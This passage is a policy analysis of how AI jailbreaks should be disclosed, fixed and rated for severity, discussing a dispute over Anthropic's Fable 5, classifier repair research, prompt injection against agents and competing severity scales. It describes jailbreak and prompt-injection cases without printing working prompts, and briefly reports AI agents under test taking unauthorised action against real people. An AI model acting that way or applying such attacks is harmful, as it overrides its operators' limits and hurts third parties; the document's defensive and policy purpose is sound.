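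Government testers can cause harm too. In its *Incident Report*, AISI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a test in which the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. This was a testing accident, not a leak of jailbreaks, but an institute that collects working attacks needs very good control of its own systems.

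### The missing threshold

Developers do not know which jailbreaks will lead a government to act. Anthropic complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and the GPT-5.6 case supports this. The government forced Fable 5 offline over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after a government institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

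The models' capabilities do not clearly explain the difference. In mid-June an administration official said other models did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. Later that month OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one cybersecurity test, ExploitBench, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Mythos Preview is older than Mythos 5, so Sol might still fall below the official's bar, but outsiders cannot check this because the threshold is classified.

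The government's defenders could answer that it was responding to the developers' conduct as well as to the jailbreaks. OpenAI had shown officials its plans, accepted a limited release and worked on the reported jailbreaks before general release. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause Fable 5. But a developer can't plan around a standard that depends on whether officials think the developer is serious enough, and Anthropic says it too had warned the government before the launch.

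The government has better reasons to keep some of the threshold secret. If it published its tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers might learn which abilities worry it most. It could still publish the kinds of harm that justify an order, the evidence it needs and how long a developer has to respond. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a severity scale that might help with this.

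It was also unclear whether the government was a disinterested judge. It had fought Anthropic for months over military use of the company's models and had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the company is challenging in court. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. A White House official told Axios that the earlier fight was completely unrelated to the order. Independent technical review before an order would make that claim easier to believe.

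But rejecting early notice to governments because of one doubtful decision would be a mistake. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary highly critical of the government's handling of the case, warns against assuming that the company will also be right next time. A developer may insist that a dangerous jailbreak is harmless, and a government that hears about it only from that developer would have no reason to look further.

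### The cost to allies

Defenders abroad need advance warning and good tools as much as American ones do. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded to the order by saying that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. French and British politicians called for AI that a foreign government could not switch off. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' overall reaction as mixed.

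An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take only a few weeks. A short delay could be reasonable if a jailbreak gave attackers a real advantage. But hospitals in Portugal or South Korea would gain nothing from stronger defences in Washington, and would meanwhile lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses.

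The export order caused more of the damage than the government's early knowledge of the jailbreak did. The United States could have told allied governments what it knew and asked Anthropic to restrict only the affected behaviour. It already has channels for this. Later in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that advanced AI could speed up cyberattacks within months. But no EU country belongs to that alliance, so ENISA would still depend on separate arrangements.

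### Reporting a competitor to a government

A finder who works for a rival company may prefer to tell a government because doing so can hurt the developer more than a bug report would. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also competes with it for business customers, as IBTimes UK points out in *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic's newest product was unavailable everywhere one day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and other companies will have noticed how quickly that happened.

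The same incentive exists across borders. A company could take a jailbreak of a foreign competitor's model to whichever regulator was most likely to restrict the model, and the developer might hear about the problem last. China already requires companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state, so a finder there may also have legal duties.

Amazon's case is weak evidence of deliberate sabotage. As one of Anthropic's largest investors, Amazon stood to lose from the suspension, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the concern extended to other companies' models. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. A rule could also reduce the temptation to sabotage by requiring finders to notify the developer and the government at the same time, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would do. CAISI or AISI could then reproduce the jailbreak and compare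 it with what other models can do before officials restrict anything. These checks might take a few days. That would be too long if attackers were already using the jailbreak to shut down a power grid, but probably not for a finding like Amazon's.

Developers may also become less willing to tell governments about their own failures. After the order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that it could discourage them from being open about future models. So far the visible effect has been the opposite. Anthropic promised to share more, and OpenAI delayed its release when the government asked. But both companies had just seen what the government could do to a model already on the market, and neither can easily disclose a jailbreak if its staff have decided not to look for it.

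## Whether a model can be fixed before an attack is published

Keeping an attack from the public makes sense only if somebody uses the time to fix the model. Software vendors usually do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI is changing vulnerability research, reports that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix, and that vendors have kept meeting this deadline. Google fixed Chrome flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, and in 36 to 45 days in 2026. No leading developer appears to publish similar figures for jailbreaks, and Google doubts that jailbreaks can be handled the same way.

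### Google's objection and the reply

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty programme because it does not consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It asks people to report jailbreaks through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google saying that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

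If Google is right, a three-month embargo would often end with the model still open to attack, and the finder would have to choose between publishing, which would help attackers, and staying silent. A few weeks may be enough for a fix if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right.

There is good evidence that strong safeguards take sustained work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said his team at AISI had broken every model it had tried, but needed about ten minutes for one and more than seven hours for another released six months later. He attributed such gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

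But an embargo only requires the developer to block the reported attack and its close variants, which is a much smaller job than stopping every future attack. Google's statement fairly describes the work needed to make a model robust in general, but it is a poor reason for refusing reports of particular attacks.

### What a developer can change

The quickest repairs are to the product around the model. In July 2025 the US testers at CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with a prompt injection, these weaknesses could let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The security firm Aurascape reported a less serious flaw in ChatGPT's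 agent feature on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks, according to a company release on Business Wire.

To fix most jailbreaks, the developer has to change how the system recognises dangerous requests. One way is to retrain the model, but Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that this is slow and expensive, so a model's safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. The developer can instead update a separate classifier, which is much smaller, without changing the model.

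Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first system against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The newer system would have blocked 0.05% and cost a fortieth as much to run as an intermediate design. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. About a year separated the two systems, which is further evidence that better safeguards take time, even if a developer can quickly update an existing classifier to cover a new attack.

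Developers can also watch for people who are trying to break the model, and ban them. AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025 and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifiers in response. OpenAI writes that by the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that the company would probably have noticed and banned them. Publishing a working jailbreak weakens this defence, because attackers can copy it and skip the trial and error that sets off warnings.

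A developer can also restrict access while it works on a repair. This takes only hours, as Anthropic showed when it shut down Fable 5. But every legitimate user loses the service too, so restricting access is hard to justify except for the most dangerous findings.

### The repair of Fable 5

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a developer fixing a particular jailbreak under pressure. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases its new classifier blocks the technique Amazon's researchers reported, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

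The new classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Finding a bug to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so a classifier can hardly block every attempt at exploitation without also blocking some repairs. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it believed Amazon's method had only got some of those requests through. The new classifier widened that margin. Anthropic passes the requests it blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so programmers usually still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

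Anthropic has not published how many more harmless requests the model now refuses. This makes the repair hard to judge, because a developer can block almost any attack by refusing enough harmless requests.

The 18 days between the US export order and the announcement that Fable 5 would return are also a poor measure of how long the repair took, because Anthropic spent part of that time negotiating with the government and reviewing Amazon's evidence. Training the classifier may have taken only a few days. Only a small group could use the model in the meantime, so Anthropic did not have to repair it while attackers were trying the same technique. In an ordinary embargo the model stays online, and every extra day carries some risk that someone else will find the attack.

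### Research on rapid response

The idea that a few examples can be enough comes from research on teaching classifiers about new attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should put less effort into a perfect defence and more into reacting quickly. The researchers tested defences on three models against six kinds of jailbreak, giving the defences a few successful examples of each kind. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at a range of harmful requests. The defences learned from these imitations and from a set of harmless requests.

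Of the five defences tested, the most effective was retraining a classifier that reads requests before they reach the model. With a single example of each kind of jailbreak, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time on average when the training included imitations of the examples, and 12% of the time when it did not.

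The weaker result for altered versions matters more for disclosure, because attackers who read about a jailbreak can change it. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 applies to the reported technique, and the company gave no figure for variants.

Even a 1.3% success rate may be too high for some dangers. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a run of failures should alert the developer. Still, Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone where one answer could cause great harm, and add that attackers who know how the defence learns may find ways around it.

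Such protection also weakens unless developers keep updating it. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own earlier verdicts, with no new human labels, misses fell from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually, but it failed for entirely new kinds of attack, and the study assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Some attacks are also much harder to learn than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested another self-updating classifier, which needed between 2 and 38 rounds of updating, with a median of 2, to reach its best performance on a new kind of jailbreak.

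Unlike these experiments, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a repair takes in a working company. The company was Sangfor, a Chinese security firm that sells a classifier to businesses that use language models. Staff first confirm that something dangerous is getting through and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. AI agents then write some 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the classifier and test it. Sangfor deploys the new version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, counting both missed attacks and false alarms, and loses no more than five points on any earlier threat.

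The whole process took 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other because the language models that wrote its training examples were weak in the language involved; staff then took over. The updated classifier also did well on three sets of published attacks not used in its training, scoring between 92 and 97.

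These are the best figures in support of Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but they do not apply directly to a company like Google. Some of Sangfor's threats were new subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than new jailbreaks. The system handles only single requests and replies, while many serious attacks on AI agents take many steps. The time was also measured from when staff confirmed a threat, after it had already got past the classifier in live use. A developer guarding against biological weapons would want to test a new version for longer before trusting it. Even so, if retraining takes a day, a developer with a similar system should be able to test a repair thoroughly within a month.

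Publication can also help defenders. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches weekly or monthly for newly released collections of jailbreaks and learns from them. A small company that receives no private reports may depend on such material, so a long embargo leaves it less protected than the large developers. But the company benefits only if the publisher releases enough detail to learn from, and attackers can read the same detail.

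### Published attacks on four leading models

FAR.AI's comparison of four models in July 2026 shows how well large developers had dealt with attacks that were already public. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the models with 1,500 attacks, built by combining techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums with a few of the researchers' own. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

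The tester contributed 385 of the 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 of the 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the tester's attacks on Grok were universal, as were almost half of those on Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two companies had thus blocked a large family of attacks that worked on their competitors' models, which is evidence against the view that jailbreaks are too hard to fix. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that every weakness it found belongs to a known class for which defences exist. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so this claim comes from the same side of the dispute as the reply to Google, but the difference between the models is too large to dismiss.

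The comparison also partly supports Google. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A developer that already has several layers of classifiers can update them to cover a new attack in days, but a developer without them will not build them during a three-month embargo. How long a finder should wait before publishing may therefore depend as much on the company as on the attack, but a rule that always gave the least prepared company more time would reward neglect.

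FAR.AI expected developers to quickly block prompts that circulate widely, so it adapted the public techniques instead of copying them exactly. If that is right, developers often respond to publication by blocking the published wording, while the underlying method still works. A finder who withholds the exact prompt but explains the method may then be disclosing the part that works for longer.

The comparison cannot show how quickly publication leads to a repair, because it has no dates for when each technique became public or when each company blocked it. It also cannot show whether Google or xAI would have acted sooner after a private report. It did not include attacks that adapt to a model's answers, or a check of whether the dangerous answers were correct. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of the report before publication. Repeating the attacks and new variants of them on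 later versions of the models would show which companies used the information.

### Attacks that work on several models

Suppose three companies receive a report of the same transferable jailbreak. One blocks it in two days, another takes three weeks and the third never replies. If the finder publishes when the first company is ready, the other two are exposed, but if the finder waits for all three, the silent company can delay publication indefinitely.

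Even in software, developers often don't respond to reports. *SoK* found that when finders send reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fix only 5% to 26% of them. In one such programme, maintainers had fixed 506 of 2,118 reported flaws by November 2026. The usual solution is to set a single publication date for every developer at the start. This works for jailbreaks if the finder first publishes only a general warning, because customers can then ask a company that hasn't responded whether it has acted.

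A repair may also achieve little if attackers can use other models. Weaker models could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, so an embargo on Amazon's finding would have protected very few people, however quickly Anthropic repaired its model.

### Open-weight models

Attackers can keep old copies of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot fix every copy before an embargo ends. They may not even need a jailbreak, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Davies said there had been much less progress in protecting models against attackers who have the weights, and the published summary of the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

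Keeping a jailbreak of an open-weight model secret therefore protects less than it seems to, because an attacker with some technical skill can get the same answers another way. A published prompt would still help people who lack that skill. A short embargo is still useful when companies offer the model as an online service, because they can put their own classifier in front of it but need a few weeks to do so. It is also useful when the same jailbreak may work on closed models, whose developers can fix them.

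In prompt injection, by contrast, the person running the model is usually the victim and wants to be protected. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to read incoming email cannot repair the model, but it can stop the model from opening patient records or sending messages without approval. The hospital can do this only if somebody tells it about the attack. Publishing a warning early, with advice on limiting what the model may do, is better here than waiting a long time for a new version.

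It is often impossible to warn everyone privately. *Policy Pulse* notes that once capable open-weight models exist, disclosure has to account for modified versions that nobody controls. The newsletter also reports CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap persists, attackers will have an open-weight model that can hack as well as today's best closed models in less than a year. Keeping a hacking jailbreak secret for much longer than that would gain little.

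### Which findings suit a fixed deadline

The evidence supports fixed deadlines for some findings and not for others.

| Finding | Suitable deadline |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the product around a hosted model, including many attacks on agents | Fixed, and no longer than for ordinary software |
| Narrow jailbreak of a hosted model that could do limited harm | Fixed, probably a month or two |
| Jailbreak that works on several hosted models | One date for all developers |
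| Universal jailbreak that could help to cause mass casualties | Fixed for revealing that it exists, but not for the method |
| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | A short period for hosting companies to prepare |
| Prompt injection against an open-weight model | An early public warning to operators |

Jailbreaks that could help someone cause mass casualties are the hardest case, because a threat to publish the method is not credible. When the deadline passes, the researcher can only announce that the jailbreak exists and whether the developer has blocked it.

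Any deadline also needs a test of when the developer has finished the fix. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it retests each reported jailbreak after acting against it, and that it used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. However, outsiders cannot tell how well a typical fix works on variants of a jailbreak.

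Developers could settle much of this by publishing records they probably already keep. For each report, they would need to give the dates when they received it, reproduced the attack, first limited it, and brought both the attack and a set of new variants below an agreed success rate. They would also need to state how many more harmless requests the model refused afterwards, and whether the attack worked again on a later version. Dates on which other people independently found the same attack would show how risky it is to wait.

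The time-to-fix figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a clearinghouse would mislead if they covered only completed repairs, because a company that fixed three easy jailbreaks in a day and ignored twenty hard ones would look very fast. The figures should therefore also include every open report and its age. If companies blocked most serious jailbreaks and their variants within two months, with few extra refusals, there would be little reason to exempt jailbreaks from the deadlines that apply to Chrome. If variants still worked after six months at companies that had made a real effort, Google's objection would be much stronger.

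## Whether developers and governments can agree on how severe a jailbreak is

Deadlines based on a jailbreak's severity work only if the finder, the developer and the government rate severity in roughly the same way. In June 2026, the US administration treated a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since published draft scales for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Both drafts compare what the jailbroken model gives an attacker with what the attacker could already get elsewhere, so the rating depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

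### Why the software scale does not fit

CVSS scores each software vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can reach and exploit it and how much doing so damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the product and the systems connected to it. A vulnerability that causes no such damage scores zero. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write malware usually causes none, so a strict grader would have to score it zero even if the malware later shut down a hospital.

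The harm from a jailbreak mostly falls on people who don't use the product, and it depends on what the attacker could have done anyway. If a free model would write the same malware without a jailbreak, the attacker gains little by getting past the safeguards of a more expensive one. A bug in a hospital's database, by contrast, exposes the same records whatever other tools the attacker has.

CVSS is also a poor guide to which software bugs to fix first. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, points out that the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a bug and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. CISA has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision procedure that takes such facts into account. Another system, EPSS, uses data from security companies that watch for attacks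 to estimate the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited within 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be hard to build because people use jailbreaks in private conversations that usually only the developer can see.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June 2026, when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft in July. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Under the July draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes.

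Capability gain measures how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts, because the attacker then needs that expertise.

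Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill meant here is skill with language models rather than the hacking skill considered under capability gain, so a jailbreak that takes great patience to operate can still produce work that would impress a professional. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

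The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. For other jailbreaks, graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique was narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because the developer can't quickly stop the jailbreak, or because combining it with another unsolved jailbreak makes it more dangerous.

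The second rule prevents a developer from arguing for a lower total when the total is embarrassing. But the developer can still influence the scores that go into the total, and if the capability gain is scored as zero, the rest of the calculation is unnecessary.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability publicly disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Two of its examples imagine that someone jailbroke a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell, which Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found then. The attacker would have gained a way into many systems, so the jailbreak gets a higher rating.

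In a third example, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same vulnerability, Log4Shell. Every scanner now detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but the baseline, which is what attackers can do without the jailbreak, has changed.

A baseline can change quickly. Security companies added checks for Log4Shell to their scanners soon after it became public, so a jailbreak that helped attackers find Log4Shell might have deserved a high rating at the start of December 2021 but only CJS-0 by the end of the month. Many servers were still unpatched, and the lower rating would have been no reason to delay patching them, because it would have meant only that attackers no longer needed the jailbreak to find Log4Shell.

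The baseline also changes as new models are released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. By September the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but twelve days earlier CAISI had also singled out GLM-5.3 among open-weight models for its hacking abilities.

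A jailbreak that got Mythos Preview to build such an attack would have had a high capability gain in April. By October it might have had almost none, if GLM-5.3 could build the same attack. Lowering the rating is reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but the lower rating isn't good news, because it fell only when more people gained access to the dangerous ability. Any published rating should therefore include its date and the tools the grader used for comparison.

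### The Amazon finding under the zero-gain rule

On Anthropic's account, the vulnerabilities in the Amazon finding were already known and other models could write the same exploit code. The capability gain is therefore zero, which is enough to grade the finding CJS-0.

A jailbreak with that rating has no severity on the CJS scale, but it can still break Anthropic's rules. The July draft classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use". Activities in this category have legitimate uses, but Anthropic expects to block them in Fable 5 until it can better verify who is asking. A lower-risk category includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and Anthropic blocks much of that category only as a safety margin.

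The administration's account leads to a different rating, but officials have published too little evidence to work out exactly what it would be. They said that other models did not exceed the bar Mythos had set, and reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. If the method could have made Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that no widely available model could find, the capability gain would be above zero and might be as high as 4. Breadth would depend on how many kinds of target the method worked against. Discoverability would have been close to zero if only Amazon, Anthropic and the government had known the method, but higher if a hostile group already had it. The overall rating could be anywhere from low to critical.

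Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic showed that other models could reproduce Amazon's demonstration, but not that Amazon's method could get nothing more out of Fable 5. A better test would have applied the method to unfamiliar software with bugs the comparison models had already missed. If Fable 5 had missed them too, Anthropic's rating of zero would have been much more convincing. If it had found several, the administration would have had a case, even though the original demonstration was harmless.

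Moussouris, the security specialist who read the Amazon report, argued against restricting the model. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, she wrote that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that removing the ability to answer them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. But her argument also suggests that there is no quick fix, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a severity rating. The draft does not make clear whether graders could use that reason to raise the rating of a jailbreak already graded CJS-0.

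### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on the framework before the comment period ends on 21 December. The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The final rating, which runs from low to critical, combines severity and likelihood.

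| Component | Anthropic's draft | Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools; 4: expert-level output or major help to experts | 0: nothing beyond existing tools; 3: abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability | 0: one action or target; 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Low: skilled prompting and many retries; high: works within a try or two | 0: an expert must steer it; 3: a novice can automate an attack |
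| Ease of discovery | 0: months of specialist work, or kept confidential; full score: public or nearly so | 0: great expense, special access or special equipment; 3: anyone can look it up |

The Forum uses capability gain as both a ceiling and a floor on the final rating. Without the ceiling, adding up the scores would give a useless trick that scored 0 for gain and 3 for everything else a total of 9 out of 12, the same as a jailbreak that scored 3, 3, 2 and 1. The floor is meant to keep a jailbreak that gives attackers a great deal from getting a trivial rating merely because it is hard to find and use.

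Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Attackers can already buy this service on black markets, so the capability gain is zero unless the model does it better. Even when the gain is zero, the developer should handle the problem under its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

The Forum's lowest score for capability gain compares the jailbroken model with other tools, but its highest, as Tom's Hardware describes it, compares the model with itself when it has no safeguards. A jailbreak that completely removes the safeguards of an old, weak model could therefore score a 3, because the attacker gets everything the model can do, or a 0, because better models already offer all of it. Anthropic's scale avoids this problem by measuring both ends by the help an attacker receives, so it would give the jailbreak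 a 0.

The Forum's draft handles secrecy better than Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique can score zero for discoverability just because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if someone else could find it in an afternoon. The Forum's draft instead considers how much money, access and equipment an attacker would need to find it. Under both drafts, publishing a method raises the jailbreak's severity rating, so anyone using the rating to decide whether to publish should calculate it both for the current situation and for the situation after publication.

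If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is accurate, both scales would probably have ranked the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol well above it, even though AISI's jailbreaks would have scored lower on ease of discovery because OpenAI had given the testers inside information. With a shared rating, officials would have had to explain why they treated the apparently weaker jailbreak more harshly.

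### Counting the affected models

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla set up, had already built a scoring system on a different principle. It does not ask what an attacker could do with other tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10 using this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

Each item in the brackets is a share between 0 and 1. Fidelity measures how much of the prohibited content the model produces. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 forbidden subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95. 0DIN gives vendors more weight than models because a jailbreak that works on several companies' products is more impressive than one that works on several versions of the same product.

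Under this system, even a perfect jailbreak of one model scores at most 6.65, less than the jailbreak in the example, even if that model is the only one in the world that could take over a power grid. The attack that David Kuzsmar reported to CERT/CC in 2025 would score high, although CERT/CC rated it low in severity. If the eight services it worked on count as eight models from at least five vendors, it earns 3.7 of the 4 points available for reach. It could earn another 3 because it worked for weapons, drugs and malware, which makes 6.7 before adding any points for the quality of the answers.

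0DIN compares the project with CVSS, and its *Quantifying the Unruly* explains that researchers needed a common language for deciding which jailbreaks to deal with first. But the score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn. Coordinators need that number, and neither the CJS scale nor the Forum's framework measures it directly, since their breadth scores count kinds of attack, not companies. It would be sensible to publish the number of affected developers next to the severity rating, without adding the two together.

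Comparing a jailbroken model with other tools can also understate the severity of a jailbreak that works on several models. Suppose that one jailbreak gets four companies' models to write an attack that no other model will write. Each company could test the other three, find that they write it too, and report a capability gain of zero. Each would be right about its competitors, but none would have recorded the jailbreak as serious. Graders could prevent this by excluding from the baseline any model that helps only because of the same jailbreak.

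### Who chooses the comparison

Long before the Fable 5 dispute, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. The choice matters much more under the new drafts, because it alone can determine whether a jailbreak gets a rating above zero.

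Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public collections of exploits and comparable resources that anyone can use, but graders have wide discretion over what counts as comparable. They might include a closed model that normally refuses the request, an open-weight model that needs costly hardware, or a tool that sells for thousands of dollars on a criminal forum. A criminal gang could probably afford the tool, but a teenager could not. A single score therefore doesn't show that the same jailbreak may help one attacker a great deal and another not at all.

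A list of comparison tools, updated every month or so by an independent body, would remove much of this freedom. The body would also need to limit how long testers may try each tool before concluding that it can't do the task. Without a limit, a developer could keep trying weaker models until one happened to succeed.

### Developers and governments as graders

The companies drafting these scales also make the models that the scales will grade. A Resilient Cyber essay argues that this raises the same doubts as software vendors maintaining their own scoring system, and would prefer the scales to be maintained by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The essay's author also has a stake in the recommendation, as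 a founding member of that project alongside people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Even if OWASP controlled a severity scale, that would not settle who applies it. A developer would still have reasons to give jailbreaks of its own models low ratings, including paying a smaller bounty, while a finder who wants money or attention would have reasons to rate them high. Under the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, neither would decide the final rating.

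Governments have shown some interest in a common scale. In June, the White House and Anthropic were working on benchmarks for rating future jailbreaks and possibly guiding government intervention, according to The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*, which summarises a Politico story. But the administration has kept its related framework for reviewing models before release private. Forlini (2026), in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only participating companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration is also keeping secret which models the framework covers and what its thresholds are.

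A government could rate jailbreaks on a public scale while keeping its own framework for assessing them secret. Officials could announce that they rated a finding CJS-3 because secret evidence showed attackers already had the method, without revealing the source. Outsiders could at least see which score the secret evidence had changed, whereas they could check nothing in a bare statement that the jailbreak threatened national security.

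The scales also leave out where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's production systems by itself. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft takes a similar view and thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. Companies would therefore have to adjust the ratings for what their own agents can reach.

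### Biological and chemical findings

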